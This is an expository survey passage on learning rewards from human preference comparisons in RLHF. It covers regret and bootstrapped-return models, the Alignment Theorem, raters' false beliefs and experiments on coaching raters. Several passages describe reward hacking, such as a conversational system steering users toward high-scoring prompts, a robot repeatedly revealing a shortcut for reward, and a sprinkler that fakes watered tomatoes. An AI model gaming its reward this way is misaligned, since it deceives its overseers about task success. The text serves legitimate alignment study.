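Developers already train language models in a nearly greedy way, to give high-scoring responses without counting the scores of later turns. If the score is a reward, this sets γ to 0. Knox and colleagues find that hard to justify for conversational systems such as the original ChatGPT, since a reply can affect everything that follows. If raters judge by regret, though, the score is the reply's advantage, which already accounts for those effects. Picking the reply with the highest score is then correct for any γ.

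The program is the same under both readings, so the success of these systems cannot show which is right. The difference matters when a developer wants to add up scores over a whole conversation. Raters usually compare replies to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. The best reply might score 5 for one prompt and −3 for another, even though both have an advantage of 0. This doesn't matter when choosing between replies to one prompt. But a system that adds up its scores could gain by steering the user towards prompts where scores happen to be high, much as the robot gained by pacing.

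To learn a reward that works over many turns, Knox and colleagues recommend fitting the regret model itself. This again raises the problem of estimating V\* and Q\* for each new guess at the reward, now for conversations with people rather than a van on a grid.

### Good judgment on the wrong map

All of this assumes that people know what the actions do. The person who wrongly believes that the walled corridor wraps around thinks going left is the right decision from both cell 1 and cell 0, but from cell 0 the robot bumps into the wall.

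Marklund and Van Roy consider a learner that knows the true layout and assumes that the person knows it too. The learner has to explain why such a well-informed person wants the robot at the left end, and the only explanation open to it is that there is something good there. The following reward function reproduces every one of the person's judgments on the true map:

| Step | True reward | Inferred reward |
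|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −1 | −1 |
| Step into the treasure | 9 | 0 |
| Bump into the left wall | −1 | 0 |

The wall is now as good as the treasure. From cell 1, the robot loses 1 by going to the wall, where it can keep bumping forever without losing more, and 5 by going to the treasure. Other reward functions fit just as well, but they all give the same best policy because the person's judgments determine which action is best in each cell. Since the fit is perfect, the engineer can't detect the mistake from the data, and more answers from this person would only confirm it.

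A learner that assumes partial return does no better. It uses the person's advantages as the reward, so the robot gets 0 for stepping left, 0 for every bump, and −4 for going to the treasure. In the previous section, a person with the same false belief chose by bootstrapped return, and the robot trained on their choices reached the treasure. The only difference is the reward for a bump, which was −1 there and is 0 here, because someone who judges the decision ignores that the robot is still in cell 0.

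A simpler reward function would at least expose the problem. If the learner could adjust only the reward for each step and the reward for the treasure, it could not put a reward at the wall. It would fit the choices badly, and an engineer might investigate why. But this works only if the engineer already knows roughly what the person cares about.

### How much people need to know

The defence of the regret model is that people often know the task. Most drivers can tell that scraping a wall is better than speeding towards it. They don't need accurate values for this, because the proof depends only on which clip is better. They also don't need to be experts. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted choices better than partial return even in the delivery game, where the best routes were hard to find.

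That is good evidence that the model can tolerate scattered mistakes. But the delivery game did not test false beliefs, which push every answer in the same direction.

The defence is weakest in the tasks where help would be most useful. Marklund and Van Roy note that one reason for building AI systems is to make good decisions where people cannot, and they expect beliefs to matter more as tasks become more complex and consequences take longer to appear. For example, a club chess player might compare clips of games played by a much stronger program. In one clip, the program gives up its queen for an attack that wins fifteen moves later, but the player cannot see that far ahead and marks the move as a blunder. A learning algorithm that treats this label as correct will train the program to keep its queen, even though the player wanted it to win.

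## Learning goals and expectations together with the bootstrapped return

The club player who marks the queen sacrifice as a blunder has the right goal but a poor forecast. If a learner fits only one function to his choices, his forecasting errors become part of the learned goal. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people choose by bootstrapped return, and propose fitting both a reward function r for what the person wants and a value function V for what the person expects. V can be as inaccurate as the person's expectations. The engineer then trains the policy on r and discards V.

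### Two axioms

The first axiom is about whole futures. An infinite trajectory is an endless sequence of states and actions, and a lottery is a probability distribution over such sequences, for example everything that might happen to a robot that starts in cell 1 and follows some policy. Write ℓ ≽ ℓ′ if the person likes lottery ℓ at least as much as ℓ′. Axiom 1 requires a reward function r such that

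$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_\ell\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right)\ge 0$$

The limit is used because the total reward of an endless run can be infinite. In effect, the future with the higher long-run average reward ranks higher, however badly it starts. If two futures have the same average, the one that starts better ranks higher.

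The second axiom connects clips to futures. Write h ≽∂ h′ if the person likes clip h at least as much as clip h′. Axiom 2 requires a policy π and transition probabilities P, right or wrong, such that

$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot\,|\,h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot\,|\,h')$$

where the right-hand side compares the lotteries that begin with each clip and continue as π and P dictate. In words, people judge a clip by the future they imagine after it, counting the clip itself. They may imagine a clumsy robot or a false map, but they have to imagine the same robot and the same map after every clip.

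### The Alignment Theorem

From these axioms, Marklund and Van Roy derive the Alignment Theorem, which has two parts. First, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return. Second, in any such pair, r is aligned, meaning that it ranks long-run outcomes as the person does. The learner therefore doesn't need to know what the person believes or check whether it has found the person's actual V.

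The first half of the proof subtracts the average reward. To see this in the corridor of eight cells, suppose that the treasure refills and the robot returns to cell 1 whenever it reaches cell 7, so that the run never ends. Someone who knows about the walls expects each round to take six steps and earn 4 points, an average of 0.67 per step. Someone who thinks the corridor wraps around expects two steps and 8 points, an average of 4. Subtracting each person's own average from every reward gives the following, with values measured relative to cell 1:

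| | Believes in walls | Believes it wraps around |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, minus the average | −1.67 | −5 |
| Step into the treasure, minus the average | 8.33 | 5 |
| Value of cell 0 | −1.67 | 5 |
| Value of cell 3 | 3.33 | −10 |
| Score of A (one step left from cell 1) | −3.33 | 0 |
| Score of B (two steps right from cell 1) | 0 | −20 |

After the subtraction, the rewards that follow a clip have a finite sum, which is the value of the clip's end state. Adding this value to the adjusted rewards inside the clip gives a bootstrapped return.

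The two people disagree about which cell is better and which clip is better. But in both columns, the step into the treasure is worth 10 more than an ordinary step. The false map changed the average that the person expects, and the same average comes off every reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r$$

Only the constant r̄ depends on the person's beliefs. Everything else that they believe goes into V.

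The second half of the proof shows that no other kind of reward function can fit. It considers only clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Two reward functions that both reproduce the person's preferences must agree on which step is best and which is worst, so we can rescale each function to give the worst step 0 and the best step 1. Suppose that some third step then gets 0.6 from one function and 0.4 from the other. We can compare a long clip that repeats this step with a long clip that contains the best step half the time and the worst step the other half. The first function ranks the repeated step higher and the second ranks the mixture higher, so one of them does not reproduce the person's preferences. The two rescaled functions must therefore be identical. This means that any r the learner finds is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and neither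 change affects the ranking of endless futures.

The theorem is about preferences, but it extends to people whose choices don't always match their preferences. If they choose the clip they prefer more than half the time, and the learner sees their choices on every pair of clips often enough, the learner can recover the preferences and then r.

This proof depends on some physically impossible clips, such as one where the robot repeatedly steps right from cell 3 and is back in cell 3 each time without walking there. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person has preferences between all finite sequences of states and actions, whether or not the environment allows them. Under the logistic rule, the learner doesn't need such clips, because it can get the same information from how often people make mistakes.

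The constant is also harmless only because the futures are endless. A pessimist who thinks the robot will bump into the left wall forever expects an average reward of −1, so the learned reward for an ordinary step is −1 + 1 = 0. If an engineer uses this reward in a task that stops at the treasure, the robot gains nothing by reaching it sooner. One remedy is to keep an extra resting state after the treasure and give it a learned reward too. Resting has a true reward of 0, which becomes 1 after the same shift, so each step saved is again worth 1 point.

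### People who think some mistakes are permanent

The proof subtracts a single average, so it requires that, in the future the person imagines, the share of time the robot eventually spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. Marklund and Van Roy interpret this as a belief that any clip has only a temporary effect on the future.

Suppose instead that the person thinks there is a pit in cell 0. A robot that falls in loses 1 point per step forever, while a robot anywhere else will go on collecting treasure at 0.67 per step. Under the first axiom, a clip that ends in the pit is worse than one that wastes a million steps and ends outside it, because a higher average eventually makes up for any earlier loss. No finite V(0) can express this, because however large a penalty the learner gives the pit, a clip with enough wasted steps will score lower.

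For short clips, giving the pit a very low value would still produce the right answers, so this is less of a problem in practice than in the proof. But the theorem does not cover people who believe an action can wreck the robot or delete the only copy of an archive, which are cases where an engineer would most want a guarantee.

### Fictitious states

People who judge clips by partial return alone also violate the second axiom, even though their choices can reveal their goals. Marklund and Van Roy's example has two states and one action. A step from state 1 has a reward of 1, a step from state 2 has a reward of −1, and the person gives no weight to what comes after a clip. The person therefore prefers a one-step clip from state 1 to state 2, which scores 1, over a clip of state 1 alone, which scores 0.

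Nobody who imagined a future in these two states could have that preference. The robot in the second clip has yet to take its step from state 1, and the worst outcome of that step is landing in state 2.

Their solution is to add an imaginary third state where every reward is 0, and an extra action that leads to it without penalty. If the person imagines the robot going there after every clip, no reward is gained or lost after the clip ends, and judging by partial return satisfies the axiom. The theorem then applies to the enlarged set of states, and a corollary extends the result to clips that contain only real states.

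If the step from each state s into the fictitious state has a reward of V(s), the imagined future can produce any values, including ones that no model of the real environment would justify. The second axiom then requires only that a clip's score be a sum of step rewards plus a number that depends on the end state alone. Even a superstitious person can satisfy this, as long as their expectations don't depend on how the robot reached the end state.

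### Fitting two functions at once

The learning algorithm needs one change from the standard method. It keeps the logistic rule and the cross-entropy loss but scores each clip with two adjustable functions, so that the predicted probability of choosing h over h′ is

$$\hat p(h,h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\hat V(s_T)-\sum_{t=0}^{T'-1}\hat r(s'_t,a'_t)-\hat V(s'_{T'})\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Gradient descent adjusts r̂ and V̂ together. In the simplest version, each is a table with one number per entry. Marklund and Van Roy note that both could also be neural networks.

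Suppose the person picks B, two steps right from cell 1, over A, one step left. If every value starts at 0, the rewards change exactly as in the first section's worked update. But the learner also raises the value of cell 3 by 0.37 and lowers the value of cell 0 by the same amount, so the predicted probability of B rises to 0.70 instead of 0.52.

At this point the learner has split the credit between the rewards and V̂ without any evidence for the split, so other comparisons have to correct it. Comparisons in which both clips end in cell 3 change only the rewards, because the update raises V̂(3) for one clip and lowers it equally for the other. As an earlier section showed, some sets of clips cannot separate r from V, however long the learner trains on them.

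After training, the engineer discards V̂ because it describes what the person expects, perhaps in a corridor that doesn't exist. The robot learns its own values by acting in the real corridor.

### Two simulated people on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward is 1 in that cell and 0 in the other 24. Both expect the robot to get one step closer to the goal with probability 0.9 at each move and to stay put otherwise. But the second person believes a robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid.

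This reverses some of their choices. The centre of the grid is four steps from the goal on either map, but the bottom left corner is eight steps away for the first person and only two for the second. Given two clips that don't touch the goal, one ending in the centre and the other in that corner, the first person picks the centre clip about 99% of the time and the second picks the corner clip about 90% of the time.

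The clips had length 3, and each followed a random walk from a random cell. To make learning harder, the researchers removed the comparisons in which both clips ended in the same cell. They rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and measured success by the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error per cell. The learner recovered the same reward function from either person's choices and needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring the error down to 0.1.

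That is a lot of choices for learning 25 rewards and 25 values. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' backflip comparisons, a person would need up to 17 hours to make them. Using a table makes the problem harder than necessary, because what the learner discovers about one cell doesn't help with the others. Marklund and Van Roy also don't report how a partial-return learner would have done on the same choices, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how much it improves on the usual one.

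Multiplying the first person's values by 2, 4 and 8 slowed learning markedly, because under the logistic rule a difference in reward has less effect on the choice when the end states differ greatly in value. If two clips end in equally good states, one extra point of reward raises a clip's probability of being preferred from 50% to 73%. If that clip also ends in a state worth 4.44 more, which is the first person's gap between the centre and the corner, the same point raises the probability only from 98.8% to 99.6%. Detecting the second difference takes far more answers, so strong expectations make the goals harder to learn even when the expectations are accurate.

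Giving all the clips the same end state makes the values cancel. This sped up learning, most of all when the values were large.

Whether an error of 0.1 is small depends on the task. On this grid the robot can stand on the goal forever, so it will behave well as long as the goal has the highest learned reward. An error of 0.1 would be too large in the three-state example with a prize of 20 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving the common state, because overrating the intermediate state by 6% of the range from the worst reward to the best is enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues think that future systems may be designed to separate ends from means, but that perfect separation may be too difficult.

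### When people choose some other way

The algorithm assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return. To see what happens when they don't, Marklund and Van Roy compared three kinds of learner across three kinds of person. The table shows whether they found the learned reward to be aligned in each case, assuming unlimited data of the right sort. The results for people who choose by cumulative advantage also assume that the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

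| People choose by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true map | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false map | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

If people choose by partial return, a learner that assumes partial return is correct. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return is also correct, because it can set every value to zero. But its extra flexibility means it needs more data, including comparisons that show the values are zero.

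The learner that assumes cumulative advantage fails with these people, as the previous section's good and bad states illustrated. Suppose staying in the good state has a reward of −0.1. The best action in any state must have an advantage of exactly 0, so this learner can't assign −1 to both actions in the bad state. If both clips in each pair start in the same state, its best fit in the good state is 0 for moving and −0.1 for staying, so the robot leaves.

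Marklund and Van Roy instead sample the clips uniformly, which also pairs clips from different states, and claim that the learner must still rank moving above staying. This claim is false for small penalties. People usually prefer either clip from the good state to a clip from the bad one, and these comparisons push both of the good state's actions up against the upper limit of 0. With a penalty of 0.1, the best fit ranks moving and staying equally. The "no" in the table is still correct, since a robot that is indifferent between staying and leaving is misaligned, but the failure is milder than they describe.

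If people choose by bootstrapped return, a learner that assumes partial return can be misled by the selection of clips, as an earlier section showed. Marklund and Van Roy add that this can happen even when V is accurate. If the values are large enough, an unlucky selection of clips can make the learner rank actions in any order. Alignment therefore isn't guaranteed, though clips with a shared start can still produce a harmless shaping term. The learner that assumes cumulative advantage has no guarantee either, because people who give every end state a value of zero are choosing by partial return, and the example with the good and bad states applies again.

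All three learners succeed when people judge decisions on a true map. The two that don't assume advantage learn advantages as rewards, with V set to zero if they have one. But this success is narrower than the others, because the learned reward ranks policies correctly only in the environment where people gave their answers. In the walled corridor, stepping left from cell 1 has an advantage of −2, and bumping into the wall from cell 0 has an advantage of −1. If the robot moves to a corridor that wraps around, those two steps lead to the treasure. A robot with the true reward would take them, but this one walks six steps right instead, because its learned reward for the two steps still totals −3.

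### The case the model does not rescue

When people judge decisions using a mistaken map of the environment, all three learners fail, including the one that assumes bootstrapped return. If someone thinks the walled corridor wraps around, a learner that fits both r and V can match their answers perfectly by setting r to their mistaken advantages and V to zero. The robot then stands at the wall, as it did with the partial-return learner.

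The model represents beliefs only in the value of the end state. These false beliefs affect the score of each step inside the clip, so the learner treats them as goals.

Whether people notice what actually happened matters here. If the believer in the wrap-around corridor chooses by deterministic regret, a bump in cell 0 has a regret of 9 − (−1 + 9) = 1, not 0, because the robot is visibly still in cell 0. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to people who choose this way with a separate adjustable number for the start state. The score then covers the change in expected return over the clip as well as the bootstrapped return.

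This extension would also suit the delivery game, where players subtracted about half of the start state's value. But it also lets the learner add a shaping term again, even when clips start in different places, because the new number can absorb the term. So a false map doesn't change the best policies, under the usual conditions on shaping, as long as people respond to outcomes. If they judge the decision and ignore the outcome, the new number doesn't help.

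### Evidence from people

Marklund and Van Roy generated their choice data from a formula. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published either a version that uses neural networks or a test of the full model on real people, with V learned from their choices. Van Roy's lecture notes of December 2025 present the model as a remedy for conflation but add no experiment. Knox and colleagues had tried a special case on the delivery game, but they calculated V from the true rewards and map, so it could not represent false beliefs.

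The closest evidence from people concerns their expectations about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same path for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed responses from 46 in each group.

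People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers in which people reported extremely high confidence.

Since the groups compared the same kinds of clips, a rule that counts only the rewards inside a clip can't easily explain the difference. But the crash video might have made safety seem more important, changing what people wanted instead of what they expected. Dandekar and colleagues have some evidence against this. Right after the video, they asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and the crash group's comments showed more concern about its abilities, as rated by the language model GPT-4. This shows that beliefs about the car changed, but doesn't rule out a change in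 goals as well.

The study's results also can't distinguish bootstrapped return from advantage, because two clips that follow the same path start in roughly the same place, and the two scores then make nearly the same predictions. Dandekar and colleagues explain their results with advantages measured against the policy the person imagines.

Unlike Marklund and Van Roy, they think people should have the agent's real limitations in mind when they answer. On a simulated grid with cliffs, they trained an agent that acted randomly half the time. It scored −7.36 on average when the simulated rater assumed that level of randomness, and −8.45 when the rater assumed a perfect agent, because it then learned to walk too close to the edge. Under Marklund and Van Roy's approach, the rater's opinion of the agent should end up in V and be discarded with it. The agent would then learn to avoid the edge from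 the penalty for falling and its own experience of moving randomly. Nobody has compared the two approaches experimentally.

A newer method, *SP3O* (2026), also scores the end of a clip but doesn't learn the person's beliefs. It models choices as based on partial return plus a noisy estimate of how good the last state and action are under a reference policy, and it learns a policy without a separate reward model. The noise can be adversarial but has a fixed limit. Someone who believes that the walled corridor wraps around overrates cell 0 by 6 points, so the limit would have to be at least 6, while the true difference between clips A and B is only 2. With that much noise allowed, the model doesn't determine which clip is better.

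### Expectations that change while watching

The driving study supports the idea that people look ahead, but it also challenges the second axiom, which requires the same imagined policy and map after every clip. People who had watched the car crash expected different driving afterwards. If one video can change what people expect, the clips they are comparing can too.

Suppose a viewer believes the corridor wraps around, then sees the robot bump into the wall and realises that there is a wall. The viewer's value for cell 0 falls from 9 to 3, so the clip of the bump scores −1 + 3 = 2. A clip of the robot stepping from cell 1 to cell 0 would leave the viewer's beliefs unchanged, so it would score −1 + 9 = 8. The learner assumes that cell 0 has one value, so it has to attribute the 6-point difference to the steps themselves. If it correctly puts the ordinary step at −1, it puts the bump at −7.

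A robot that avoids walls too strongly does little damage here, but the opposite error is more worrying. A step that reveals good news, such as a hidden shortcut, raises the viewer's expectations, and the learner records the increase as reward for that step. The robot could then earn reward by revealing the same shortcut repeatedly. Similarly, a clip of skilful driving could make people expect more skilful driving, and the learner would reward driving that looks skilful. In both cases the learner mistakes a means for an end, which the model was meant to prevent. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling the person as holding a range of possible maps and updating it during each clip, but they don't work this out. The value would then depend on the whole clip, and the learner would need some other way to separate it from the reward.

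The reward function also depends on the assumption that the person's goals attach to the same states that the learner records. Van Roy's notes point out that people may keep track of the situation differently. Suppose the person wants the robot to fetch a parcel from cell 0 before it goes to the treasure, but the learner records only which cell the robot is in. The learner then records the step into the treasure the same way with or without the parcel, though the person cares about the difference. It can give that step only one reward, which will depend on how many of the clips showed a robot with a parcel. To do better, the learner would have to work out both what the person keeps track of and how much they care about it, but the Alignment Theorem takes what the person keeps track of as given.

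## Changing the questions people are asked

Marklund and Van Roy take people's answers as given and look for a choice model that explains them. Engineers can instead choose a model first and then try to get people to answer as it assumes. For example, if raters reliably judged only what happens inside a clip, a learner could use partial return without knowing anything about their beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this with people: showing them the scores a model uses, training them to apply the model, and rewording the question.

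### Three interventions

Most of the experiments used the delivery game from the earlier study by Knox and colleagues, so the researchers again knew the true rewards. Each experiment had a control group and one group for each target model. The researchers measured how well the target model predicted people's answers, then fitted reward functions to random subsets of the answers and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal.

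In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score", and another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". The control group saw neither, and nobody was told to use the numbers. After exclusions, 124 people remained, each of whom judged 35 to 50 pairs. The experiment tests how far people can be influenced, but showing them these numbers is not a practical method, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the engineer is trying to learn.

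The second experiment trained people before they judged pairs of clips, with ten people per group and 50 pairs per person. One group learned to work out the "score so far", which is the partial return. Another learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. This is the bootstrapped return with optimal values. It gives the same ranking as regret here because both clips in a pair started in the same place and every move had a certain outcome. Both groups practised on other maps with feedback and saw no scores during the test. In the test, the first group was asked which path had the highest score so far, while the control group was asked which path they preferred, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of the new question.

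The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret question was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table includes two follow-up experiments. Accuracy is the percentage of answers in which people picked the clip that the target model ranks higher.

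| Intervention | Target model | Control accuracy | Accuracy with intervention | Learned rewards, against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 | better |
| Scores shown | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 | better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 | worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 | better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 | better |
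| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 | better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 | better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 | better |
| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 67.8 | 69.4 | better |
| New question, random outcomes | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 | mixed |

Showing people the scores and training them in the same game each had a statistically significant effect for both models, partial return and regret. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return. Untrained people already answered more in line with regret than with partial return, which left less room to push them towards regret.

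People do not always follow a displayed number when comparing clips. In the robotics study *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect.

The training results come from small groups, and the significance tests treat each answer as independent, although each person gave about 50. The researchers also excluded 9 of the 19 people in both the control group and the partial-return group for poor comprehension or inattention, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Learning to calculate the best possible final score may have taught people the game as well as the choice model.

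### Carrying the training to a new game

Engineers don't know the reward function for a real task, so they have to train raters on a different one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the delivery game and tested them on another game, in which a spaceship crosses asteroid fields to reach Earth and the payoffs are different.

Training in partial return carried over but training in regret did not, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue. The regret group averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They also rated themselves as worse at working out their score, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Because untrained people already lean towards regret, the researchers suggest encouraging quick, intuitive judgments of regret instead of teaching people to calculate it.

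The regret group's answers produced better reward functions than the control group's, even though they fit the regret model no better. With ten people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

### Better answers, worse rewards

The "worse" entry in the table shows that getting people to follow a model does not help if the model cannot recover the reward. People trained in partial return followed it much more closely than the control group, but the partial-return learner found near-optimal policies less often from their answers.

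The likely cause is the unknown constant that can be added to the reward of every step. To determine this constant, the learner needs suitable pairs in which one run ends early, but the researchers had chosen the clips mostly by random moves. When they added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one van reached the destination early, the partial-return learner did better at every sample size.

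The same learner did well with answers from people trained to judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the learner was learning advantages and using them as rewards, which can work, as shown earlier. An engineer who plans to fit partial return might get a better policy by training people to judge decisions, at least when those people know the map.

### Random outcomes

In the ordinary delivery game, every move has a certain outcome, so good decisions and good results go together. To separate them, the researchers added tunnels. A van that enters one comes out of another, chosen at random. They also defined a third choice model, change in expected return, which scores a clip by

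$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V_*(s_T) - V_*(s_0)$$

This is the negative of what an earlier section called deterministic regret, so it counts luck as well as the quality of the decisions.

Their tunnel example compares a clip that has the best outcome with a clip that shows the best decision. Suppose a van is six moves from a destination worth 50 points, and each move subtracts 1 point, so the van's position is worth 44. It can drive on, or use one move to enter a tunnel with two equally likely exits. One exit is a single move from the destination, so it is worth 49. The other has a sheep on it, which subtracts 50 points and ends the run. Entering the tunnel is worth −1 + (49 − 50)/2 = −1.5 on average, 45.5 less than driving on.

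| Clip | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Drives one step along the road | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the tunnel, comes out near the destination | 4 | 45.5 |
| Enters the tunnel, hits the sheep | −95 | 45.5 |

Someone who judges by change in expected return picks the lucky van over the careful one 98% of the time, while someone who judges by regret almost never does.

Unlike bootstrapped return, change in expected return subtracts the value of the start state. It also assumes that the person knows the true transition probabilities and expects optimal behavior afterwards, whereas Marklund and Van Roy let V reflect any errors in the person's beliefs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests of the more general model to future work.

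With the tunnels in place, the researchers asked one group which path reflected better decision-making and another "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped the second question would draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly improved the fit to its target model, though the second significantly improved the fit to regret, which was unintended. Knox and colleagues had suspected that a question's wording could influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes, but the researchers could not control this with these two wordings.

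### Whether coaching distorts preferences

Coaching people on how to answer might change the preferences that the answers are meant to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to compare clips. A passenger can say which of two taxi rides cost less and which driver chose the better route, and neither answer alters what the passenger wants. The learning algorithm goes wrong only if it treats an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

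The results support the claim that training changed the rule people used, rather than simply teaching them the rewards better. If people had only learned the rewards better, their answers should have fitted both models better. But answers from people trained in partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group's answers did.

The experiments could not show whether training changed what people wanted for themselves, because the researchers had assigned the goals by teaching everyone the payoffs. A direct test would need people with their own goals and a way to measure those goals other than the coached answers.

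The reply is also more convincing for games, where a player can add up coins and fuel, than for other tasks. A person comparing two conversations with a chatbot has no such score and has to decide what is good in itself and what is good only for its consequences. Practice examples with feedback will influence that decision, because whoever writes the feedback has already made it. Practising on an unrelated task reduces this risk, which makes the spaceship result useful, though the researchers still taught people the payoffs of the new game.

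People trained to use partial return had doubts about the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 out of 7, while the regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. People in the partial return group probably wouldn't have called many of their answers preferences. A learner can still use such answers if it treats them as reports of what happened inside the clip.

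Uncoached answers are not a neutral standard either, because "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide whether to judge the driving, the result or the prospects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they thought an AI system would learn from them. The case for coaching is therefore strongest when the question has a clear meaning that people can apply. Asking people to pick the better decision does not solve the problem of false beliefs, since a person with the wrong map will sincerely pick the wrong one.

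### Showing more of the run

Engineers can also reduce the role of expectations by continuing each clip until its outcome is visible. In the walled corridor, clip A goes one step left from cell 1 and clip B goes two steps right. If the robot then heads straight for the treasure, A becomes an eight-step run worth 2 and B a six-step run worth 4. Even someone who believed that the corridor wraps around now sees the robot walk the long way, and picks B with probability 0.88. Nothing remains to be expected after either run, so bootstrapped return and partial return are the same. (As an earlier section showed, clips that stop early but share an end state also remove the person's expectations.)

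The drawback is that each answer covers more behaviour. If the robot wastes five steps after clip B, B's total falls to −1 and the person will probably prefer A. That judgment is correct, but the learner then faces what researchers call the credit assignment problem: it has to spread one answer over 19 steps instead of three, and use other comparisons to work out that the end of B was bad and not the beginning.

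In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) chose longer trajectories to avoid relying on a wrong model of how people judge short clips. Their runs lasted 100 steps in a tomato-watering grid, 192 in a pandemic simulation, 300 in a traffic simulation and 5,760 in a simulation of blood glucose control. They cut each glucose run into three because the full runs used too much memory.

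One method makes credit assignment easier by starting from a rough reward function written by a person and learning only a correction to it. When the rough function ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the training loss discourages changes to rewards in the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers rewards in the other one. In the tomato grid, the robot can visit a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, and the correction needs to remove the reward for visiting it. The method matched or beat the alternatives tested, and it is designed to work best when the rough function sets rewards too high.

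These results show what a learner can do with long comparisons, but not whether people can make them. A program used the true reward to supply every answer, and each round took between 361 and 6,241 answers. The program also applied a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so in a glucose clip of 1,920 steps, the first 500 carried more than 99% of the weight. A person watching the same clip might care most about how the patient was at the end.

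Some outcomes take too long to unfold for raters to see them. When raters judge a language model's advice, developers can show them simulated consequences instead, which a later section covers.

### Asking for forecasts

If people's answers mix what they want with what they expect, an engineer can also ask them what they expect. Economists have done this for decades. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that choices alone are a poor basis for studying decisions under uncertainty, because different combinations of goals and expectations can lead to the same choice.

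One of his examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign of fairness, but a selfish proposer may make the same offer. Suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to divide and thinks that each dollar offered adds 10 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. Offering $5 earns $2.50 on average, while offering $4 or $6 earns $2.40. Asking proposers how likely they think the other player is to accept each offer would help tell the two motives apart.

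The same approach works in the corridor. After clips A and B, each person is asked how many more steps the robot will need to reach the treasure. The person who knows about the walls says seven after A and four after B, which makes A two steps longer than B overall. The person who thinks the corridor wraps around says one and four, which makes A four steps shorter. The first person picks A with probability 0.12, so A's score is 2 lower than B's. The second picks A with probability 0.98, so A's score is 4 higher. Using their forecasts, the learner infers the same goal for both people, with a penalty of 1 per step, even though they tend to choose opposite clips.

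The question has to be about events. Asking how good the robot's position is would only return V, which already combines goals with beliefs.

Manski requires only that the forecasts faithfully describe how people see their situation, even if they are inaccurate. In a 1994 survey, Americans put their chance of being burgled in the next year at 16% to 17% on average, while 3% to 5% of those surveyed a year later reported a burglary. An economist who assumed people knew the true risk might conclude from their spending on locks that they minded burglary several times as much as they did. The average forecasts about health insurance were close to what happened.

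Getting faithful forecasts takes care. When Dominitz and Manski asked students what they would earn with and without a college degree, the computer first explained probability, then flagged inconsistent answers and let students revise them. The researchers gave no reason why a student might end up with or without a degree, because a reason could change the forecast. Someone asking about a robot would likewise have to avoid hinting that a clip was chosen because it turned out well. Manski also suggests letting people answer with a range, such as 30% to 70%, because some people say 50% to mean they have no idea.

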